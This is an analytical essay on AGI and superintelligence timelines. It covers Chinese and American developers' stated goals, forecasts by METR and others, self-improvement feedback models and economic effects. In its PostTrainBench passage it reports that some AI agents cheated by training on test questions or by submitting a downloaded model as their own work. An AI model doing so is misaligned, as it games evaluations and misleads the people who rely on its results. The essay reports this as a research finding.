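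*巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光，重磅计划公布* (可, 2026) describes the plan's four research areas in detail. One is long tasks, where Zhipu wants models to keep learning throughout a project, using a new kind of memory, and to split a goal such as designing a cancer drug into thousands of smaller jobs. Another is systems of many specialised agents that share out work, review code and allocate resources among themselves.

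Full self-training comes closest to Wu's final stage. Tang expects good human-written data to run out soon, so he wants AI systems to generate new training material by competing with each other. He also wants them to rewrite their own code inside a secure sandbox, so that human engineers' speed no longer limits how fast the systems improve. 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山* (2026), a media column about the letter, notes that such competition already works in code, mathematics and games, where machines can easily check answers.

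Tang's remaining area is safety. He promises resources of around ten billion, presumably yuan (about $1.4 billion), for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find out how a model's internal workings produce its decisions. That would be an unusually large sum for this kind of research, and outsiders should be able to see from Zhipu's accounts whether it spends anything close to that.

Zhipu's firmest date is the end of 2027, when it plans to have spent all the money from a new share sale. It announced the sale, which is meant to raise about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion), two days before the letter. By the end of June it had already used more than 93% of the money from its stock market listing in January. According to 字母榜, the new money is for research and computing, commercial expansion and acquisitions, and working capital. So part of it will go to expanding the business, despite what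 Tang wrote about quick earnings. Money for the interpretability work would have to come from the research budget, and if the work cost ten billion yuan, it would take about a third of everything raised.

Tang was also writing for investors. Some early shareholders had just become free to sell their shares. 钛媒体's *巨浪已来，还是压力已至* (2026), a commentary from the technology site TMTPost, interprets the letter partly as a request that the market value Zhipu by its chance of leading the age of AGI instead of by this year's profit. An undated goal suits that request because investors can't use a quarterly report to show that the company has missed it.

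*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026), published by DigiTimes, reports that Tang discussed self-improvement again in November 2026. He called it a critical path to AGI that could transform research but would create new risks for human oversight. Alibaba and Zhipu are therefore counting on the same route as OpenAI. OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for its automated researcher, but neither Chinese company has set a date for anything comparable.

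### The other developers, and the sceptics

Yan Junjie, the founder of the Shanghai developer MiniMax, told his staff on July 10, 2026 that he would take no salary until the company achieved AGI. He also promised to give shares worth 4% of the company to long-serving staff over four years, and another 1% to support open-source work. Neither 可 nor 字母榜 mentions any test for when he could start drawing his salary again. His announcement came a day after MiniMax's shares fell almost 18%, when early investors became free to sell, and while the company was raising about HK$16 billion.

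DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose cheap and capable models surprised American developers in early 2025, closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, for 50 billion yuan. In a recruitment notice that month, it told applicants that humanity was on the eve of AGI. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said for years that the company was aiming for AGI, although 字母榜 takes the notice as a sign that this goal is new. Liang told the Chinese business publication Waves in July 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years, which would put it between 2026 and 2034, and that it would come within our lifetimes. No Chinese developer has come much closer to giving a date.

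Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, also says his company's aim is AGI but gives no year. ByteDance, which created TikTok, set up a group called Seed Edge in early 2025 for long-term research on AGI, and gave no date either. Tencent talks mainly about products. In 2025 KrASIA reported that Tencent's strategy was to apply AI to its existing businesses before expanding outward, while ByteDance's was to integrate its models tightly with its applications.

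Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, is the best-known sceptic. He said at a conference in Paris in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away, and he has long urged developers to focus on applications. His forecast is old for this field, but it puts AGI at least three years later than almost all the American dates.

| Developer | Stated goal | Date for AGI or ASI | Other dates |
|---|---|---|---|
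| Alibaba | ASI, in three stages | None | 380 billion yuan by early 2028; over 20 gigawatts by 2032 |
| Zhipu | AGI equal to all human intelligence together | None | Touch High until mid-2028; new money spent by end of 2027 |
| MiniMax | AGI | None | Staff share awards until 2030 |
| DeepSeek | AGI | Two, five or ten years from 2024 | – |
| Moonshot | AGI | None | – |
| ByteDance | AGI as long-term research | None | – |
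| Tencent | AI in its existing businesses | None | – |
| Baidu | AI applications | More than ten years from 2024 | – |

afraw, who spent five weeks visiting Chinese AI companies and innovation parks in 2025, found Li's practical attitude widespread and writes of an AGI "faith gap": people use the word constantly and don't believe in the thing. In Shanghai, founders and researchers were still watching Silicon Valley closely, ready to sprint after its next breakthrough.

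Caution, as well as disbelief, may explain why some Chinese developers give no dates. In 2020 the Chinese authorities cancelled the record share offering of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, after Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma had criticised the country's regulators. A wider crackdown on technology companies followed, and afraw recounts that many founders stopped describing grand futures in public. American founders who name an early year can expect headlines and investment, while Chinese founders have had more reason to fear the attention. Their silence about dates is therefore weak evidence of what their companies privately expect.

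### What the national plan means by 2030

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with goals for three dates. By 2020 China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries. By 2025 it was to make major breakthroughs and lead the world in some technologies and applications. By 2030 its AI theory, technology and applications should be world-leading overall, and China should be the world's main centre of AI innovation. The plan also aims for a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030, and related industries worth more than 10 trillion.

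In this plan, "leading" means being ahead of other countries across a wide range of work. China could achieve that with excellent factory robots, medical software and research papers, without ever building an AGI. The plan lists mathematical theories of general AI among many topics for basic research, but it sets no target for building AGI. It was also written five years before ChatGPT appeared, when few people outside a handful of laboratories thought of AGI as something to set a date for.

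In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to developing AGI and guarding against its risks. The following month, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote AGI. But the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and the city's measures deal largely with the computing power, data and large models that companies were already using.

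China's main national AI programme today is AI+, launched in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy. Matt Sheehan, an American researcher quoted in afraw, observed that the policy document "doesn't cite AGI as the driver of these changes" and contains relatively little about frontier development. Neither that document nor the 2017 plan sets a deadline for AGI.

### Whether China is racing

In a March 2025 submission to the US government on its forthcoming AI action plan, OpenAI described China's intentions in much starker terms, warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The 2030 date presumably comes from China's 2017 plan. The law professor Abiri (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* as an example of how companies use the idea of a race. Anthropic's *2028* also presents China as a determined competitor.

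Rendall and colleagues see no obvious public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they note that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are missing. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which Rendall and colleagues compare to earlier interest groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from competitive policies and exaggerated foreign threats.

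In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body that advises Congress, explicitly recommended racing to AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. China's 2017 plan and AI+ contain no comparable proposal.

The two camps are partly arguing about different claims. China can be determined to lead in AI by 2030, as the 2017 plan proposes, without racing to build superintelligence. OpenAI's sentence summarizes the first ambition tolerably well but is poor evidence of the second. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between Chinese and American models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This is also poor evidence of a race to superintelligence, because Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to catch up whatever they thought about superintelligence.

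Motives don't settle the matter either. OpenAI had an interest in persuading Washington that it faced a rival, but the rival could still be real. Chinese companies gain from talking about superintelligence even if they have no serious plan to build it. For example, Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose more than 9% at one point after Wu's 2025 speech.

New evidence has also emerged since the sceptics gathered theirs. The works that Rendall and colleagues cite on whether China is racing all appeared by April 2026. They include, as a contrary view, an October 2025 NBC News report on Chinese talk of superintelligence. Tang's letter, DeepSeek's recruitment notice and Alibaba's self-improvement experiment came later, and they make it hard to maintain that only Americans want to build AGI or ASI. But these are companies' plans, and they do not show that the Chinese government has adopted the goal or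 that anyone in China is sacrificing much else to get there first.

A government that was racing would have to make sacrifices of that kind, and outsiders could see some of them. It would concentrate scarce chips on a few enormous training runs, leaving fewer for companies that want to use AI now. In August 2026 the head of Alibaba's data centres, whom 叶 quotes, said that almost every chip was busy training models or serving users. If Beijing ordered Alibaba to move most of its chips from serving users to training, outsiders could learn a lot about the government's priorities.

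A Chinese government racing for lasting dominance in AI would probably stop companies from giving away their best models. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under a licence that lets anyone, including Americans, use and modify it, which would be odd in such a race. A ban on publishing the strongest models would suggest a race, although a government worried about misuse might impose the same ban. An official plan that named AGI or ASI as a goal, set a year and made a ministry responsible would be stronger evidence. The absence of such a plan is some evidence against a race, but weaker than it would be in a country with a free press and a legislature that questions the government.

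How Chinese developers would respond to an American slowdown depends on whether they are following or racing. If they are mainly following, as afraw's conversations in Shanghai suggest, they would probably slow down too, because they would lose the American work they learn from. If they are racing, they would use the time to get ahead. American companies have so far been unwilling to slow down and find out. Rendall and colleagues think that China may feel compelled to race if enough people come to believe that it already is, so the companies' warnings about a Chinese race could help cause one.

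## How much weight the stated dates can bear

The American dates come from people who need investors, staff and government support. Forecasters outside the companies used to expect AI of this kind much later, but some now expect it as early as the companies do, or earlier.

### What outsiders forecast

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The combined answers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the team's 2022 survey. But the 50% date for when machines could fully automate every occupation was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the answers must have depended heavily on the wording.

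Both dates are outdated, because the respondents gave them before AI agents could do much useful work. Their views on what would happen after those dates have held up better. The team asked them about the argument that once AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. More than half thought this at least as likely as not, and opinion had hardly changed since 2016.

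The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, revises its dates every few months. It forecasts when the first "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a leading company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave even odds of reaching this point before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all put this point in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Few developers have predicted anything so demanding that early.

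The group extended several trends, including how much faster AI company staff say AI makes them and how much of Anthropic's research work AI already does. Most of these extrapolations gave a date between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The group also ran its computer model of AI progress and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. In half of those, the superhuman researcher arrived by February 2027. But in August the same model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. Lifland and colleagues have some possible explanations for the error but no firm conclusion, which is a reason to trust the model's next output less.

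The 1.7 comes from an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company until late October, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They tracked an index that combines scores from many tests. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the index grew about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has grown 29 points a year since. METR estimates the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible assumptions produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

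The earliest of the independent forecasts rests largely on confidential data from Anthropic, one of the developers, so the public cannot check much of the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Other people also moved their dates after the METR assessment. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many sceptics haven't moved their dates. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026), who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, accepts that they are evidence about the automation of AI research. But he argues that they don't show whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else, the step that people with later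 dates mostly dispute. Learning other kinds of work may require data that no amount of AI research can supply.

### How earlier predictions turned out

The developers have done better with narrow predictions than with broad ones. OpenAI met its target for a research intern on time, by its own definition. Altman predicted in 2025 that systems able to work out novel insights would arrive in 2026, and that year's mathematical proofs show that they did. He also expected agents to join the workforce in 2025, which was too early at least for OpenAI, where the typical researcher still made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. Musk predicted AI smarter than any single human for 2025, but it did not arrive that year. Anthropic told the White House to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, a period that has not ended yet, and has since extended its forecast to 2028.

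These cases are too few to give a success rate, but they suggest treating a date for a defined piece of work differently from a date for AI "smarter than any human". There is no test for the latter, so its date can slip every year without anyone having to admit an error.

Independent forecasters have erred in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November 2026, their group thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

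*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that proved too low. In January, Cotra predicted how long the software tasks that the best model could complete half the time would take a human expert by the end of the year. Her central guess was 24 hours, and she gave a one in five chance to more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by November the best models were completing tasks that would take an expert about a working week.

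Companies have a financial reason to name early dates, and Anthropic's early date also helped its case for export controls. But a company can also have reasons to play down its progress. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

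In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Crossing such a threshold invites scrutiny, so a company near it has some motive to understate what its models can do. Rivalry is another motive, since Anthropic said its redactions were meant to keep useful information from other developers. An outsider therefore can't correct for bias just by adding a few years to the date a company gives.

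### The feedback loop behind the early dates

Nearly all the early dates rest on the assumption that AI will take over much of AI research. Otherwise, progress depends on hiring people and buying chips, which are both slow. With AI doing much of the research, each improvement could help produce the next, though that may not be enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

The usual model adapts one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general. Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given chip, and R the research effort. Then

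growth rate of A ∝ R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort, because twice as many researchers usually achieve less than twice as much. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and progress speeds up if λ is greater than β.

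Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1, and a first doubling that takes one year, small differences in β matter a great deal:

| β | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.15 times | 20 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. In the top row, the doubling time shrinks so fast that the equation fits infinitely many doublings into less than eight years. Nobody expects that to happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains that the equation goes wrong by treating improvement as continuous, when a new model has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He proves that, however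 large the gain from each generation, growth can reach infinity by some fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

He thinks this is very unlikely. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but improving the main stage of training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. He expects accelerating progress as machines replace people, then steady growth at a much higher rate, and finally a plateau.

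The steady growth could still be extremely fast. If each generation doubles A and takes at least three months, growth in the case with β = 0.8 stops accelerating after ten doublings, and A then increases sixteenfold a year. A government trying to keep up would hardly notice that growth was no longer accelerating toward infinity.

Rendall and colleagues consider the philosopher David Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2025) perhaps one of the strongest arguments on the other side. Thorstad objects that good ideas become harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and that physical limits eventually stop any growth. He also argues that large increases in computing power have tended to produce much smaller gains in what AI can do. He considers claims of a runaway process extraordinary and thinks they need much better evidence than their supporters have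 offered.

Ord's framework can account for most of this. Harder ideas correspond to a higher β, slow steps set a minimum generation time, and physical limits are one of the ceilings that end his final phase. He would probably disagree about the small gains from computing power. He points out that progress in chess looks steady on the usual rating scale but exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because the rating is a logarithm of those odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one.

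Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer. Nobody knows β for AI research precisely enough to tell 0.8 from 1.2, and it could change as researchers use up the easier ideas. Ord himself concludes that the returns over any limited period cannot show whether growth will run away. He also notes that when A stands for efficiency, as in the equation above, the model describes a growing supply of labour rather than growing intelligence. Running a thousand times as many copies of a mediocre researcher is not the same as having a brilliant one. He doubts that even unlimited computing power would let current methods master work that can't be scored automatically.

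### How much AI research AI can do

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent got one of four small raw models, one of seven tests to prepare it for, one high-end graphics processor and ten hours. The agents could search the web but got no starter code or data. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, raised the raw models' weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The makers' own post-trained versions of the models scored 51.1%.

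The agents' gain was smaller than it looks, because the raw models scored 18.1% when they were just shown a few worked examples. On a narrow goal, though, an agent could beat the professionals. One trained a Google model to call software functions correctly 89% of the time, compared with 67% for Google's own version, which also had to be good at many other things. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own.

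These scores date from March 2026, when the best agent already scored more than twice the 9.9% of a model released the previous September. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several later systems that did better by organising the agents' work more tightly.

METR's time horizon covers a wider range of software work. METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model would succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with a doubling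 time of 3.6 months.

At that pace the horizon would reach a working year in the summer of 2028, a few months after OpenAI's target for an automated researcher. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, but hardly affect the doubling time. A horizon error of that size would shift the 2028 date by only about four months.

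The meaning of a one-year horizon is much less certain. The human times in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come from people new to the project, who are slower than the regular staff would be. Most of the tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models do noticeably worse when people judge their work as a whole. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast early growth in the horizon may therefore have been easier to achieve than it appears on the chart.

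Better models can also make human researchers faster. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered only one task, which had a clear measure of success.

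Models do much worse when nobody has set the goal for them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals on which experienced researchers had given confident verdicts. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human expert.

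Models are much better at pursuing a research goal than at choosing one, and people at OpenAI still do nearly all the high-level planning. An automated researcher that worked only on problems people gave it could greatly speed up AI research and might be enough to meet the 2028 target. But it would give less reason to expect AI to keep improving itself without people.

### What could hold it back

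Chips are the most immediate limit, because AIs that do research need them both to think and to run experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the feedback loop with a fixed supply of compute. He argues that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed without experiments holding it up, which rules out the strongest claims that compute is a bottleneck. Compute could still become one later, especially if some new methods work only at a larger scale. Tadepalli thinks that growth in compute for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI contributed less to it, and a chip shortage would slow progress more than the AI Futures Project allows for.

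Predictions of an imminent slowdown have not come true so far. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* noted that the horizon was growing tenfold a year and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been moving compute into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and could not keep raising its share forever. In November the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months, which is the same tenfold yearly rate, but the slowdown may still come in 2027.

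Money could run short too, and Genewein and colleagues' estimates can be used to calculate roughly how long the delay would be. If spending on compute stopped growing while chips and algorithms kept improving at their estimated rates, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of elevenfold. Four years of progress would then take about six and a half, moving a date of 2030 to the middle of 2033. The delay would be longer if improving algorithms requires more compute for experiments.

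Electricity and construction matter more for the later dates. The data centres for the 2027 models are presumably running or nearly finished, but those for 2030 still need sites, equipment and power. Alibaba is already short of equipment, according to Wu. Running models more efficiently could make up for some of the missing power, so the limit is not absolute.

Unreliability could keep a system out of important jobs for years after it looks superhuman in tests. A model with a one-week horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length. If failures came at random at a constant rate, it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less. At the present doubling rate, reaching 99% on week-long tasks would take almost two more years. But failures are not really random. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third and always failed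 on another third. An organisation that learned which tasks the model reliably completes could rely on it for those much sooner.

There is hardly any evidence about physical work. METR's tasks and PostTrainBench both consist of work on a computer, while a robot learning to repair a roof has to practice in real time with real materials. The measurements give some support to a date of 2028 for automating much of AI research, but almost none to any date, 2030 or later, for surpassing people at every task.

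## Superhuman systems in the economy and national power

An AI that could automate research but not repair a roof would still make some countries stronger than others, because armed forces depend on science, industry and tax revenue. OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with senior national security figures, argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run shifts in economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons. One of its examples is the marine chronometer, a clock used to work out longitude at sea. Merchant ships needed it, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

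### From economic use to national power

Using AI in the economy affects security partly by speeding up research. Navies plan their submarines decades ahead, assuming science will advance at its old speed. If AI sped up research on detecting submarines tenfold from 2030, that field would make a century's progress by 2040. AI can also increase production. A country whose mines, factories and power plants need fewer people can make more of everything, including arms, and its government can buy more arms without taking a larger share of the economy.

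Private companies pay for most of the AI in the United States. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI already exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. A government can benefit from this spending only if it can obtain and use the systems. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told the group that an armed force unable to absorb AI is like someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. The group proposes measuring how much AI output of a given quality a country can produce, and how quickly it could redirect that computing power to a national purpose once it decided to. By the second measure, a country with many chips scattered among private companies could do worse in a crisis than one with fewer chips under tighter control.

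A country that supplies AI to others gains influence over them, since it can delay an update or cut off the service. New technology can also make a country less dependent on others. Germany's invention of the Haber–Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, reduced its need for imported saltpetre to make explosives. Researchers now hope to use AI to find substitutes for rare earths, a group of metals used in many weapons and electronics. But a society that relies on AI for its electricity, payments and food supply has more to lose when the AI stops working.

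### Why growth lags behind ability

Suppose that a project takes 100 days and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 9, the other 10 stay as they were, and the project takes 19 days. It goes about 5.3 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could not get it below 10 days, so the whole can never go more than ten times faster. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, then

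overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally described computers that split a job among many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to people working with AI.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
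| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

A country with weaker AI can gain more from it by using it for more of the work. AI that is 100 times faster than people but does half the work roughly doubles the overall speed, while AI that is ten times faster and does 90% of the work multiplies it by 5.3.

People may also change how they divide their time. A team with 100 days could spend 10 on the human part of its work and 90 on the AI part, and get 9.1 times as much done. But this gain depends on the extra AI work being useful without more human work. A drug company that screened ten times as many molecules would still have to test the promising ones on patients.

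Checking AI's work might be the last human job. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI did 99% of the work, the 1% that is essential human oversight would hold back runaway growth. That rules out infinite growth, but the table shows that the work could still go up to 100 times faster.

Charles Jones, whose 1995 model underlies much of the debate about self-improving AI, has studied the same problem for whole economies. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat output as a chain of tasks that cannot fully replace one another. If every task but one had unlimited output, total output would equal the output of that one. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, private-sector productivity would have grown 87% less since then. Improving existing machines would have done little, because people would still have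 been doing the other tasks and limiting total output.

They then simulate two futures. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and annual growth rises only to 2.5% by 2075. In the second, AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, and growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These figures are preliminary and rest on what they call a "heroic measurement", for which they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses had automated and in which years.

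The simulations also don't assume that machines can do every task in 2030. In this model, growth explodes once machines take over the last weak links, so AI that surpassed people at all tasks, including physical ones, would remove the main reason for the delay. Jones and Tonetti's results are evidence against fast growth from AI that surpasses people at most tasks.

### A century of progress in a decade

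*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI is more likely than not to produce a century of technological progress in ten years or less. That decade would start soon after AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking that human researchers do. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. In the paper's conservative scenario, the research effort supplied by AI would grow fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, even if companies could no longer train larger models.

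The estimate uses an equation of the same form as Jones's to convert research effort into progress. Under that equation, fitting a century of progress into a decade requires roughly 600 times as much research effort by the decade's end. Effort grows far more than that in the conservative scenario, enough to produce progress that would take over 300 years at the present rate.

They accept that experiments, laboratory equipment and drug trials would slow progress, so they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold. They also argue that researchers with almost unlimited thinking power would design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Fast enough progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could also offset slower fields in the average.

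The estimate depends heavily on how well thinking can replace physical work. In the version of the model that includes laboratories, thinking has a weight of 70% and physical inputs 30%, and the two are multiplied together with those weights as exponents. Ten million times as much thinking, with no more laboratories, then counts as about 79,000 times as much research. Under the rule in the 90% example, with the same weights, it would count as at most 3.3 times as much. The first figure is far above the required 10,000 and the second is far below even 600, although both assume the same progress in AI.

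Neither rule fits all research. Mathematicians need few physical inputs, while drug trials have to wait for patients' bodies to respond. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a harsher assumption, that extra researchers eventually can do almost nothing useful except wait for experiments, and concede that their case is then no longer clear. Their point about averages is also weaker for national power than for progress in general, because a country could make a century's progress in mathematics in ten years and still have too few shipyards.

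MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to deal with that shortage in an "industrial explosion". Their example is a robot that costs $100,000, plus $25,000 a year to run, and works about five times as many hours as an employee on $50,000 a year. If it could do the employee's job, it would pay for itself in less than six months. Factories that mostly built more factories could double in number every two and a half years, growing sixteenfold in ten. But MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

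They also warn that an industrial explosion could shift power away from democracies. An authoritarian government might get its people to consume less so that more output goes into new factories, or ignore environmental rules. When factories can build factories, a small difference in the share of output reinvested grows into a large difference in industrial strength.

### The American economy in the third quarter of 2026

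American statistics do not yet show such an acceleration. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to a revised government estimate that Axios reported in "U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter" (November 2026). The upward revision reflected consumer spending as well as business investment fuelled by the expansion of AI. But building a data centre counts as output whether or not the AI inside it later makes anyone more productive.

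Output per hour is a better guide to that. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in "Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent" (November 2026), reported that it rose 2.1% over a year in businesses outside farming, at the low end of the range of growth rates for the past two years. MacAskill and Moorhouse's century in a decade would mean growth of about 13% a year in a broader measure of productivity, which counts machinery as well as labour. They expect the acceleration to begin only after AI matches human researchers, so the current figure does not refute them.

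In the same quarter, employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total earned from producing the country's output, according to "Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy" (International Business Times, December 2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Income can move from wages to profits when machines replace workers, but also for other reasons, such as weaker competition between companies. Gross domestic income also includes the wear and tear on equipment, so workers' share can fall when companies buy expensive chips that soon go out of date.

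None of these figures separates the effect of using AI from the effect of building it. They also cover only the United States, so they can't show whether it is gaining on China. Strong quarterly growth doesn't show how much of the new capacity a defence ministry could use.

### China's AI+ and America's export programme

*Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), from China's State Council, sets a target of more than 70% penetration of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The devices include phones, cars and wearables, so China could get close to 90% through ordinary sales of new phones without its factories becoming much more productive.

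Official progress reports are also hard to check. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports, citing the government's economic planning commission, that AI penetration in key industries has passed 80%. It does not define penetration, so a mine with one AI camera might count as much as a mine that AI largely runs. Some of the narrower targets are easier to check. According to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026), the plan for the software industry is to have 100 flagship agents and AI development platforms in more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028.

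The American government has put much of its effort into selling AI abroad. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies for its American SI Exports Program. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", but the products are not superintelligent. Salesforce's package, for example, consists of cloud computing, data management and AI agents. Each group had to offer everything from hardware to applications (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). American diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments as options to choose from, and the chosen groups get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Chip exports are still subject to controls, which the department tightened the week it chose the groups.

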